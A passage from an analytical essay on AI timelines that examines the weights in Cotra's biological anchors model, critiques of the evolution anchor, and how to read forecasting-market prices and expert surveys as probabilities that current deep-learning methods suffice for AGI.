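| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon network | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of them | More than any anchor | 10% | 100% |

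Cotra chose four of the seven weights directly and derived the other three from two cumulative estimates. She estimated an 80% chance that the compute required by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and a 90% chance that the compute required by the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. She then assigned weights to the four anchors that require the least compute. The long-horizon anchor got what was left of the 80%, the evolution anchor got the ten points between 80% and 90%, and "none" got the remaining 10%.

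The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight because Cotra thought the shortcuts could plausibly shorten a horizon of months by a factor of 100 or 1,000, to hours or days. Shortening it to seconds or minutes would take a factor of 100,000 to a million. She still gave the short-horizon anchor 20%, because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might take most of the compute used in training.

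The 80% rests on Cotra's view that the long-horizon anchor is a cautious default. It assumes a model ten times the size of a brain, a need for data that grows about as it does in existing networks, and no shortcuts. If even that failed, it would probably be because training got stuck before finding a good model, or because the estimates of size or data were too low by several powers of ten. She saw no strong reason to expect either. The same simple training procedure had already produced models with many useful skills, including language. Networks in 2020 could not learn new skills quickly, but they were very small compared with brains. Her framework implied that they should be somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice, which she did not think was obviously inconsistent with their performance.

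That last point is weak support, because one would expect small networks to learn poorly whether or not large ones eventually learn like people. Cotra allowed that someone could reasonably assign a probability of about a third instead of 80%, though she could not see how it could be much lower.

To support the 90%, she pointed out that machine learning had needed little computation to do things that evolution took ages to produce. Training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution. If the same amount of computation produced equal results in both cases, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first tiny jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Engineers could also improve on nature. Natural populations are as large as their habitat can feed, which is probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence because clever animals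 die by accident too.

Cotra's remaining argument is that experts' pessimism about deep learning is compatible with the evolution anchor being enough, because few of them have thought about training on that scale. The evolution anchor involves almost twenty powers of ten more computation than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. The argument removes an objection but provides no positive evidence, since nobody has experience of such a training run. Cotra called a 25% chance of "none" defensible, but did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more.

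Her two concessions affect the forecast very differently. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that the model gives transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Suppose a reader lowers the 80% to one third, proportionally shrinks the weights of the five anchors that require less compute, and moves the lost weight to the evolution anchor. If the evolution anchor contributes nothing by 2050, the probability of transformative AI by then falls from 47% to about 20%. The figure would be somewhat higher in practice, because the evolution anchor's curve extends to much lower amounts of training compute.

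### When no anchor is enough

The seventh hypothesis has no curve of its own, because Cotra had no way to estimate how much more than evolution's total the training would need. When she turned costs into dates, she assumed that there would be no transformative AI this century in that case, an assumption she called somewhat conservative. If u is the probability of "none" and G(t) is the forecast given that at least one anchor is enough, then

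F(t) = (1 − u)·G(t)

This is the two-branch formula with w = 1 − u and B(t), the curve for a missing insight, set to zero until 2100.

The median of F is the year in which G reaches 0.5/(1 − u). When u is 10%, this is 0.5/0.9, or the 56th percentile of G. If u rises to 25% and the weights on the six anchors shrink in proportion, the median moves to 0.5/0.75, the 67th percentile. The model's published median is 2052, and linear interpolation between that point and the model's figure for 2100 puts the new median in the late 2060s. The exact median would probably be a little earlier, because the curve rises faster early in that period. If u were 50%, the median would be the 100th percentile of G, and F might not reach 50% this century.

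Raising u to 25% also lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2100 from 78% to 65%, and the chance by 2030 from 8% to a little under 7%. The probability for every date falls by the same proportion, so dates with a lower probability lose fewer percentage points.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* offers a sharper test of how much u can matter. The XPT was a forecasting tournament that included superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier contests. With their estimates of computing costs and spending, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly for that probability, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. For u to explain the whole gap, u would have to be about 90%, but the gap surely has other causes, such as different weights on the anchors or fear of regulation and war.

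Setting B to zero makes the forecast later than it should be. If researchers had a 30% chance of finding another route by 2100 when no anchor is enough, the chance of transformative AI by then would rise by 3 percentage points with u at 10%, and by 7.5 points with u at 25%. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought the model probably understated the chance of late arrival for a similar reason, and that it overstated the chance of early arrival because of unforeseen obstacles. Her own median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

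### Steady progress and breakthroughs

The costs in the table assume the algorithms of 2020. In a section that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints, Cotra distinguished two ways algorithms could improve. Steady progress lowers the cost of training that would already work, while a breakthrough makes training broadly feasible when it was previously impossible or astronomically expensive.

Cotra based her estimate of steady algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which compared image recognition networks from 2012 to 2019. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation to match the best of 2012, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with halving times of two to three and a half years. She argued that large groups of researchers can work directly on an image recognition benchmark, but nobody can yet measure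 progress on training a transformative model, so improvements have to carry over from other tasks. She admitted she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, and the model's largest error turned out to be in this area.

She also capped the total reduction in required training compute by 2100 at a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000 for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 10,000 for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000 for the evolution anchor. At her halving times, every anchor would reach its cap before 2060, so the caps matter more than the speed of progress in the second half of the century.

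By 2100 the evolution anchor would still need about 10³⁶ FLOP. The model allows the price of computing to fall until a dollar buys 10²⁴ FLOP, and spending on one training run to rise to 1% of the largest economy's output, which would be about $2 trillion after 80 years of 3% growth. That would buy 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, about twice what the evolution anchor needs and 200 times the roughly 10³⁴ that the long-horizon anchor needs. From projections like these, Karnofsky concluded that even the high-end anchors will probably become affordable this century. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* rejects that conclusion as inaccurate. The evolution anchor, at least, is only narrowly affordable, since its median requirement would cost too much if the price of computing stopped falling one power of ten sooner.

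The model's users can account for breakthroughs by letting u, the probability of "none", fall as researchers find new ideas. The spreadsheet has one entry for this probability in 2025 and another for 2100. In a copy with Cotra's weights filled in, it falls from 10% to 3%. The other seven percentage points move to the anchors, so after a breakthrough, transformative AI is possible at some price but doesn't arrive until someone can pay it. Relaxing the no-arrival assumption in this way adds about 6 points to the forecast for 2100. The drop from 10% to 3% also implies a 70% chance of finding a missing insight within 75 years, but because "none" starts with so little weight, even a very different guess would hardly change the forecast.

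### What the 90% measures

The 90% is roughly Cotra's confidence in current methods, and so her value of w, only for the claim that those methods are enough at any price. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the rate in her video game example, the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP would have cost a trillion trillion dollars in 2020. Even the short-horizon anchor's median would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world produced in a year.

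That reading has another problem besides money. Under the evolution anchor, human designs have done very little to reduce the work. Training starts from something as primitive as a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells, and the enormous computation goes into discovering the network design and learning method that researchers lack. This is a search for an algorithm, so it is a stretch to call it scaling a known one. A defender can reply that evolutionary search is an old method in computer science, so researchers lack only the computers to run it. That reply supports the any-price claim, but it doesn't show that an AI company could reach transformative AI by making its language models larger.

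The long-horizon anchor raises a milder version of the same problem. Engineers would use a familiar training procedure, but the model would have to develop a much better way of learning during training. Language models already do this to some extent. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, though Cotra noted that these were mostly tasks a person could do in under a minute from a description alone. If the ability grows with model size and longer tasks, it counts as scaling, but this is less clear if engineers first have to invent a new kind of training environment.

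Some of the anchors that require less compute are even further from current practice. A network with as few parameters as the genome has bytes would need a new design, and a large model that learned as efficiently as a child would need a big advance in learning from little data. Cotra ordered her hypotheses by the compute they require, so a running total of their weights can include a hypothesis that depends on a new idea before one that needs more compute but no new idea.

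A reader who wants w from her table therefore has to choose which rows to add. The short- and medium-horizon networks, which look most like what companies already do, add up to 50%. Adding the long-horizon network gives 65%. All the anchors except evolution add up to 80%, and including evolution gives 90%. These sums are approximate, because Cotra counted a hypothesis as correct if any training run succeeded with about the amount of computation it predicts, whatever the method looked like. An idea that researchers could find in two to five years would count towards the 90%, though a sceptic might consider it a missing insight. This ambiguity doesn't affect Cotra's forecast, because each anchor has its own dates and those that need the most computation come late.

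### Evolution as an upper bound

The 90% depends on the estimate of evolution's total computation, 10⁴¹ FLOP, being a safe upper limit or close to one. Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra had counted only the computation done by neurons. Neurons fire in response to an environment, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating that environment, just as a program learning Go needs a board. Because the estimate omits this computation, it could be too low by an unknown factor.

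*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of the computation needed to simulate the environment in which evolution took place. Sempere's lowest is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, equivalent to running Minecraft for as long as neurons have existed, which is negligible beside Cotra's 10⁴¹. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰. The forecaster Ege Erdil got 10⁴⁵ by converting the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into computation at the most efficient rate physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that rate with the actual efficiency of a human brain, then of a whole human body, and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, both slightly below Cotra's figure. These lower totals are reassuring only if weather, chemistry and bodies did no more useful computation per unit of energy than a brain or a body does, which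 is close to what the critics dispute. Ahuja and Schmidt also spent about 20 hours trying to estimate directly how much computation a sufficient environment would need before giving up.

Cotra expected running an environment to take much less computation than running the model inside it. Supplying text takes almost none, and the game worlds that researchers used for training took about as much as the programs that played in them. An extra 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second for the environment would add less than half to the computation needed for the neurons, which matters little in an estimate that could be wrong by several powers of ten. Spread over the Earth's surface, it would give every square of ten metres by ten metres about 10¹² FLOP per second, roughly what a good graphics card provides. That should be enough to simulate a physical world if it only needs detail at the scale of larger animals.

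It would not be enough if every nematode needed surroundings that rich. Giving each of 10²¹ nematodes 10¹¹ FLOP per second would raise the total to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Nobody has yet found a good way to determine what level of detail intelligence requires.

Erdil raised another problem, which would remain even if simulating the environment took little compute. People can only observe an evolutionary history that produced people. If most planets with animals never produce anything similar, the Earth's history may have been unusually lucky, and repeating it might take many attempts. He estimated that correcting for this could raise the compute estimate by up to a factor of a million. By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, considered evolutionary search so inefficient compared with modern training that he cut the anchor's weight to 3%.

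The disagreement hardly affects Cotra's median. The evolution anchor's 10% weight adds almost no probability before the 2050s, so pushing it beyond 2100 would hardly move the date, and would lower the chance of transformative AI this century by less than ten percentage points. The objection matters more to people who use the anchors as limits, as Karnofsky recommends in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. A sceptic who rejects every anchor that requires less compute might still expect transformative AI by 2100 because evolution's total will be affordable by then, but a total of 10⁴⁷ FLOP would not be. If a large part of the evolution anchor's weight belongs under "none", the objection also lowers w, the probability that 2020 methods would have been enough with some amount of compute, from 90% towards 80%.

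## Reading a probability off forecasting platforms

Cotra's weights are one person's judgement, whereas forecasting platforms collect the judgements of many people. Users of these platforms have written several questions about the methods behind the first AGI. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities, and the site scores them once the answer is known. On Manifold, they bet play money called mana. A YES share pays one mana if the answer turns out to be yes, so people usually read a price of 0.44 mana as a probability of 44%.

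The broadest of these questions is Metaculus's on whether the first AGI will be based on deep learning. Barnett opened it in June 2020, and it stays open until the end of 2099. In October 2024, the 267 forecasters had a median of 95% and a mean of 84.8%, according to Barnett's question page. By mid-November the mean had risen to 85.1%, a change that one person could cause by moving from 10% to 90%. A year later the median was still 95%, and there were only seven more forecasters.

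### The minority behind the 95%

The mean (84.8%) is about ten points below the median (95%) because some forecasters gave much lower probabilities. The upper half of the forecasts must average between 95% and 100%, so the lower half must average between about 70% and 75%.

Very different groups of forecasters could produce that average. If everyone else said 95%, it could come from about 32 people at 10%, which would mean roughly one forecaster in eight thinks deep learning probably won't be enough. It could also come from about 60 people at 50%, in which case nearly a quarter think the odds are even and nobody thinks they are worse. Some of the low numbers may also date from 2020, before most people had used a language model.

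Someone choosing a mixture weight can use either the median or the mean of the forecasts. Treating each forecaster as equally likely to be right gives the mean, which puts the chance that the first AGI is not based on deep learning at 15%, compared with 5% for the median. In the earlier example, where the two branches differ by 30 points, using the mean would change the forecast for year ten by only three points. But it would triple the weight of the slower branch, which supplies much of the late tail. The argument for the median is that it gives little influence to people who answered carelessly or as a joke.

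### Narrower questions

Most of the narrower questions are on Manifold. In *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a system qualifies if attention does more than half the work of passing information between the parts of its input. The market is void if there is no AGI by 2049. Another market, *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, allows many more modifications, including recurrent connections and external memory, but the answer is no if there is no robotic AGI by 2100.

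Other markets concern language models. Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?* is about AI far beyond human ability, and the site also lists a price for the first AGI. Manifold's *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* closes in 2030, though its creator promises to extend the date if necessary.

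The market closest to the any-price claim is Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*. The answer is yes if some possible design is unambiguously both a language model and AGI, and all the world's computers on the day the market opened could have trained and run it. That is a generous limit on computing power, but the any-price claim has no limit.

| Claim | Source | Date | People | Probability |
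|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first AGI is based on deep learning | Barnett | November 2025 | 274 | 95% |
| The first AGI is a transformer | Manifold | 1 February 2026 | – | 51% |
| The same | Manifold | 23 February 2026 | – | 44% |
| The first robotic AGI is transformer-like and arrives by 2100 | Manifold | February 2026 | 8 | 31% |
| The first AGI is a language model | Manifold | July 2025 | – | 47% |
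| The first superintelligence is a language model | Manifold | July 2025 | 7 | 41% |
| Tweaking current language models leads to AGI (closes 2030) | Manifold | July 2025 | 27 | 19% |
| A language model could be AGI, using the world's computers | Manifold | June 2025 | 98 | 74% |

The values do fall as the claims about the first AGI get narrower, but nearly all of the fall comes between deep learning and transformers. Below that, the prices are too noisy to rank. The transformer market moved seven points in three weeks, and the price for a language model lies within that range. (A language model does not have to be a transformer, so even a higher price for it would not be a strict contradiction.)

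The big drop also coincides with a change of site, so some of it may reflect differences between Metaculus and Manifold users. The comparison is cleaner when the same people price several possibilities at once, as in Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*. In May 2026 its traders gave 7% to transformers scaling best, 50% to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 5% to some other large foundation model, and 38% to a paradigm shift such as JEPA. The first two add up to a 57% chance that transformers remain central, not far from the prices in the transformer market. Since JEPA would still count as deep learning, the 38% is compatible with the 95% on Metaculus.

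This market had only nine traders and 127 mana in trades, so the percentages are little more than a few people's opinions. The 50% answer also doesn't determine w, because it combines breakthroughs that AGI requires with those that only make it cheaper. The value of w for transformers could be anywhere from about 7%, if all of those breakthroughs are required, to about 57%, if none are.

Two markets give a rough estimate of whether language models will reach AGI before other methods do. In July 2025, the market on whether a language model could be AGI was at 74%, and the market on whether the first AGI will be one was at 47%. Taken at face value, these prices imply a 27% chance that language models could get there but something else would do so first, which is more than a third of the cases where they could. The 19% for tweaking current models is much lower than the 47%, but the two would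 be consistent if traders took the 2030 deadline seriously and gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then.

### How long transformers stay ahead

Some questions cover dates near enough that forecasters expect to learn the answer. In August 2025, 65 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median probability of 90% that the best language models at the end of that year would still descend from the transformer. At the time, the forecast on the same site was 92% that transformers would lead most language benchmarks in January 2027. The probability should fall with time, because transformers have longer to lose their lead, yet it was higher for the later date. Differences in wording and forecasters may explain this, but it suggests that gaps of a few percentage points between such forecasts mean little.

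The 92% covers about 17 months, up to the January 2027 date in Aldred and elifland's question. If the chance of losing the lead is constant, that is about 6% a year, and transformers would have an even chance of still leading after 11 or 12 years. Ten months earlier, only 13 forecasters had answered, and they gave 72% over about 27 months. At that rate, the chance that transformers still lead would fall to even in under five years. Somebody who expects AGI in 2030 and somebody who expects it in 2037 could therefore give very different probabilities that it will be a transformer, even if they agree completely about what transformers can do.

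### Conditioning on arrival

Questions about the first AGI exclude cases where AGI never arrives, and the transformer market also excludes cases where it arrives after 2049. The market's price is therefore an estimate only for cases where AGI arrives by the end of 2049, and current methods are more likely to be enough in those cases than in general.

Suppose that w is 70%. AGI arrives by 2045 in 90% of the cases where current methods are enough and in 40% of the cases where an insight is missing. The probability that current methods are enough and AGI arrives by 2045 is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. The probability that an insight is missing and AGI still arrives by then is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. Among all arrivals by 2045, current methods therefore account for 63/75, or 84%. With A and B for the chances of arrival in the two branches, and v for the share of arrivals in which current methods are enough:

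v = w·A / [w·A + (1 − w)·B]

Using 84% as w would count the advantage of early arrival twice. The two-branch formula would then put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.4, or about 82%, instead of the correct 75%.

A forecaster can recover w by converting v to odds, dividing by A/B, which is 2.25 in this example, and converting the result back to a probability. A price of 44% for transformers would then imply a w of about 26%. The correction is usually smaller when the deadline is far away. If AGI arrives by 2100 in 98% of the cases where current methods are enough and 80% of the cases where they aren't, a price of 95% implies a w of about 94%. But if there is a substantial chance that nobody ever finds a missing insight, B stays well below A even for distant deadlines, and the correction doesn't disappear.

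Another effect works in the opposite direction. The 84% figure is based on the assumption that current methods always produce AGI first when they are enough. If a new method produces it first in a fifth of those arrivals, the share of first AGIs built with current methods falls to 0.8 × 63/75, or 67%. The platform's value would then be slightly below the sufficiency probability.

Some markets, like the one on robotic AGI, settle as NO if there is no AGI by the deadline, so their prices also reflect the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in time. With the same numbers and a deadline of 2045, the price should be 63% if current methods always win when they are enough, and 50% if a new method beats them in a fifth of those cases. So traders who all believe that w is 70% could correctly produce prices of 84%, 67%, 63% or 50%, depending on the market's rules and how often a new method wins.

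The definition of AGI also affects the probability, because an easy test favours existing methods. Metaculus has a separate question about when the first general AI system will appear. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* arose from the worry that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new abilities for itself, could pass. In April 2026 its seven traders gave a 76% chance that the test was too weak. However, *Forecasting AGI* points out that the Metaculus criteria include robotic skills, which could delay a pass for a system that already matched people at every purely intellectual task. Changing the test could therefore move the date by years and change which methods pass first.

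### Who decides what counts

A future AGI will probably combine several kinds of software, so a market's rules for hybrids matter. The transformer market, which has the most detailed rules, requires attention to account for more than half of the parameters in the layers that pass information between positions in the input. A system with 45% attention and 55% state-space layers, which carry a running summary forward, would not count as a transformer, even if engineers had changed the proportions only to save money. A transformer trained by a new method would count, although that method might be the insight that current systems lack.

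If nobody can tell how much of the model is attention, the judge relies on the developers' description. This gives the company some influence over the answer, and it may prefer to call the model "post-transformer" for marketing reasons.

An AGI consisting of a language model inside a large harness of ordinary code would count as a transformer, because only the core model matters in the transformer market. It would also count as a tweaked language model, because that market allows other software as long as decisions go through the language model. But it might not be "unambiguously" a language model. One commenter compared such a system to a car, which nobody would call a motor with seats. In the robotic AGI market, a commenter objected that a system made of several transformers and other parts may have no meaningful core.

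Some markets depend more on opinion. The creator of the superintelligence market will use his own judgment to decide whether a system is superintelligent, and will hold a poll on whether it is a language model. A more serious problem, which a commenter raised, is that people may build an AGI that then designs the first superintelligence, and nobody can say what design it would choose. Language models could therefore be enough for transformative AI even if the market resolves to no.

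Forecasters also expect changes that don't fit neatly into these categories. In June 2026, 60 forecasters expected a public model with neuralese recurrence by late December 2027, according to the related questions listed beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*. Such a model would feed its internal numbers back into itself instead of having to write out its reasoning in words. It could still qualify as a transformer, and it isn't strictly a missing insight, because researchers already know the idea. But someone who defines current methods as those used in today's chatbots might still count it as new.

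### Weak incentives

The market on whether language models are capable of AGI is the most useful for estimating w, but it has the worst settlement problems. A single example would prove that a language model can be AGI, but disproving this would require ruling out every possible language model. Several commenters complained that the market could probably never settle as NO. If traders agree, they should pay more for YES than the probability they assign to the claim would justify.

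One user, Mira, pointed out that the claim could be trivially true. She proposed a transformer with weights set so that, run in a loop, it would execute every possible program a little at a time, including any program that is an AGI. The market's creator changed the rules to exclude a system that takes 1,000 years to answer a question.

He also warned about two biases unrelated to language models. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone has a reason to bet on NO, because mana would be of little use to them if language models reached AGI soon. Traders who aren't worried have a reason to bet on YES, because a YES would probably settle the market sooner and they would get their winnings earlier. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out.

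Long waits for a market to settle discourage traders from correcting a bad price. Suppose the price is 74% and a trader is confident that 50% is right. A NO share costs 0.26 mana and is worth 0.5 on average, an expected profit of 92%. If the market takes 50 years to settle, the return is only 1.3% a year, so almost any quicker bet is a better use of the trader's mana.

Questions that settle sooner attract more interest. In September 2024, Manifold's market on whether deep learning would hit a wall by the end of 2025 had 164 traders and about 35,000 mana in trades. Its price of 23% concerned a sharp slowdown in progress, which could happen whether or not current methods are eventually enough. At about the same time, the market on the capability of language models had 72 traders and about 7,400 mana. Its price then swung widely:

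| Source and date | Traders | Probability that language models are capable of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, September 2024 | 72 | 61% |
| Manifold, December 2024 | 88 | 48% |
| Manifold, February 2025 | 91 | 60% |
| Manifold, April 2025 | 96 | 75% |
| Manifold, June 2025 | 98 | 74% |

Commenters responded to real news in this period. They argued over reports that gains from training on more text had levelled off, and one later pointed to the rapid improvement of Anthropic's models at programming. But one trader also pushed the price from 40% to 65% by spending 500 mana, half of what Manifold gives each new user for free. A forecaster who copied w from this market in December 2024 and again in April 2025 would have raised it by 27 points. With the earlier gap of 30 points between the branches, this change would add about eight points to the forecaster's estimate of the chance of transformative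 AI within ten years.

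## Using surveys and researchers' stated odds

One trader moved Manifold's market about language models by spending 500 mana. Survey results can't be moved this way, but respondents aren't rewarded for being right, and they often answer with words such as "unlikely" rather than probabilities. To estimate w from a survey, a forecaster has to work out who answered, which claim they had in mind and what number their words stand for.

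### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, 24 researchers chosen by its president at the time, Francesca Rossi, wrote a report on the state of the field. The society also surveyed its wider community. The survey in AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Most (67%) were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19% worked in corporate research. About half (53%) were in North America, 20% in Asia, and 19% in Europe.

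According to the report, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed this finding to the scaling of large language models, which turns it into a judgment on the language model claim. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* left out the probability and reported that 76% of respondents thought scaling would not be sufficient.

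Both outlets also describe the figure as 76% of 475 people, which may be wrong, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% of them answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% those in the report's chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics are multiples of 1/160, which suggests about 160 respondents. If a similar number answered the questions on AGI, the 76% represents roughly 120 people.

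The smaller number would widen the usual margin of error from about 4 percentage points to about 7. Self-selection could matter more. If people who doubt scaling were twice as likely as everyone else to answer the AGI questions, they would make up 61% of the whole sample. If they were half as likely, they would make up 86%.

### Why 76% and 95% can both be right

The median Metaculus forecaster gives a 95% probability that the first AGI will be based on deep learning. That is compatible with the AAAI result, because AGI could require a new idea within deep learning as well as scaling.

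Still, the two groups probably disagree. Among the AAAI respondents who answered the question about reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, would make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. They seem to expect a hybrid, and it is unclear whether a half-symbolic system would count as "based on" deep learning. If these researchers had answered the Metaculus question, many might have given a probability well below 95%.

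The word "scaling" also lowers the AAAI result relative to w. The sufficiency probability allows for ordinary refinement, such as better training recipes, but a strict reader could take "scaling up" to mean only more computation and data. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the word more loosely. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that scaling up "also involves innovation". Someone who expects much of the progress to come from refinement could call success through scaling alone unlikely and still put w at 60%.

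What counts as "current" also depends on when the survey was taken. Live Science reported that some respondents saw the absence of GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, five months after AAAI published the survey. Companies have also trained their models much more heavily on reasoning since the survey. A forecaster who now counts that training among current methods can't assume that the respondents would give the same answer.

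Two larger series of expert surveys are better known for their forecasts of AI's timing and effects than for what they report about methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews both. In the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert expects AI to rank with a "technology of the century" by 2040. Both results are evidence about the curve F(t), but neither determines w, because someone can expect AGI soon and still believe that an insight is missing, if they also expect it to be found quickly.

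### Turning "unlikely" into a number

The 76% is the share of people who doubted that scaling will work, and we can infer little from it about how confident each of them was. Subtracting it from 100% therefore doesn't give a 24% chance that scaling will work. If all the doubters meant a 40% chance and everyone else meant 60%, the average probability would be 45%. If the doubters meant 5% instead, the average would be 18%.

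Some institutions have published scales that assign probabilities to such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for anything up to 33% and "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%. American intelligence agencies use 20–45% for "unlikely" and 5–20% for "very unlikely". The AAAI respondents had no reason to follow either scale, but the scales show that careful people can use the same word for quite different probabilities.

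The last column gives the average over all respondents if the doubters split equally between the two answers, each answer represents the midpoint of its range, and the other 24% of respondents gave scaling an average chance of 70%.

| Scale | "Very unlikely" | "Unlikely" | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | 0–10% | 0–33% | 25% |
| American intelligence agencies | 5–20% | 20–45% | 34% |

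The assumptions affect the estimate more than the choice of scale does. If all the doubters had chosen "very unlikely" and the others were evenly balanced, the average would be about 16% on the climate scale. If all the doubters had chosen "unlikely" and the others averaged 90%, it would be about 46% on the intelligence scale. The survey is compatible with any average in that range, for the claim as the respondents understood it.

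The median is lower than these averages suggest. More than half of the respondents were doubters, so the median respondent was one too, and that person's probability on the intelligence scale is between 5% and 45%.

### What individuals have said

A few people have given their own odds. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gave some of the clearest in *Will scaling work?* (2023), after presenting a debate between a believer in scaling and a sceptic. He put 70% on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware producing AGI by 2040, and 30% on the sceptic being right that language models and anything roughly like them will fail.

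The debate depended on whether there would be enough training data. Patel's sceptic estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ FLOP to train and need 100,000 times more text than seemed to exist. The sceptic saw no way round the shortage unless models could produce useful training data for themselves. The believer answered that models had only just become good enough for researchers to try this. Once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, training can reward the success and make the next one more likely.

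Patel thought it "pretty clear" that some amount of scaling would produce transformative AI. His 30% therefore mostly reflects doubt about whether anyone can scale that far in practice, and his probability that enough scaling would work, whatever it cost, must have been well above 70%.

His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for scaling to succeed after 2040. In the two-branch formula, his 70% is w·A, the probability that current methods are enough and AGI arrives by the deadline. If he had thought that current methods had a 10% chance of missing the deadline even if they are enough, A would be 0.9 and w would be 0.7/0.9, or about 78%.

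According to the show notes of the Limitless Podcast, Patel gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. AGI by any route must be at least as likely as AGI by scaling, so this estimate contradicts his higher one for scaling unless he made them at different times or defined AGI differently. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel was puzzled that people who expected AGI soon were also enthusiastic about reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. He argued that if companies were close to a system that learns as people do, they wouldn't need to train it in each skill separately.

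Hassabis's odds are harder to determine. He told Kantrowitz at Davos in January 2026 that it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough or whether AGI needed "one or two more" really big innovations. If pushed, he said, he would probably choose the second view. He named continual learning, better memory and long-term planning as likely areas for the breakthroughs. According to at least one second-hand account, he puts even odds on transformers alone being enough, which would be consistent with a slight lean towards needing something more.

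The Marketing AI Institute reports that Hassabis also gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Unlike his other 50% estimate, this one doesn't specify which methods would be used. His test for AGI is also unusually hard, which lowers w. He told Kantrowitz that AGI must be able to do everything the human mind can, including inventing a theory like general relativity, and must also have physical skill.

Older statements need more care. *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, an essay from February 2017, predicts that if strong AI arrives within about a hundred years, it will result from a conceptual breakthrough and not only from scaling and small changes to existing deep learning. Because the prediction is conditional on arrival, it concerns v in the earlier formula, the share of arrivals in which current methods are enough, rather than w. The essay's phrase "I believe" suggests that v is below 50%, but not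 by how much.

The essay lists backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's numbers, as a major advance, and several new network designs as minor ones. Engineers introduced the transformer a few months after the essay appeared. If a transformer became the first AGI, the author would have been right only if the transformer counted as a major advance, and the author could classify it either way.

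| Who | Date | Odds or words | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* | February 2017 | "I believe" | If strong AI arrives within about a century, it will take a conceptual breakthrough |
| Patel | December 2023 | 70% | Scaling, better algorithms and better hardware produce AGI by 2040 |
| Patel | December 2023 | 30% | Language models and anything roughly like them fail |
| Patel (Limitless Podcast) | – | 60% | AGI by 2040, by any method |
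| Hassabis (Kantrowitz) | January 2026 | Leans against | Existing ideas, scaled up, are enough for AGI |
| Hassabis (second-hand) | – | 50% | Transformers alone are enough for AGI |
| Hassabis (Marketing AI Institute) | – | 50% | AGI by 2030, by any method |

### Who leans which way

Laboratory staff have a stake in scaling because their companies raise money on the promise that larger models will be worth the cost. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. But laboratory staff also see results that outsiders don't. Patel assumed that he would have expected AGI sooner if he had seen the unpublished research.

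Their interests also differ. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that the depth of Google DeepMind's research staff was an advantage, because the company could pursue both scaling and entirely new ideas. That staff would be especially useful if AGI needs one or two more inventions. So when Hassabis leans towards thinking that an insight is missing, he isn't making a straightforward admission against interest, though he may still be right.

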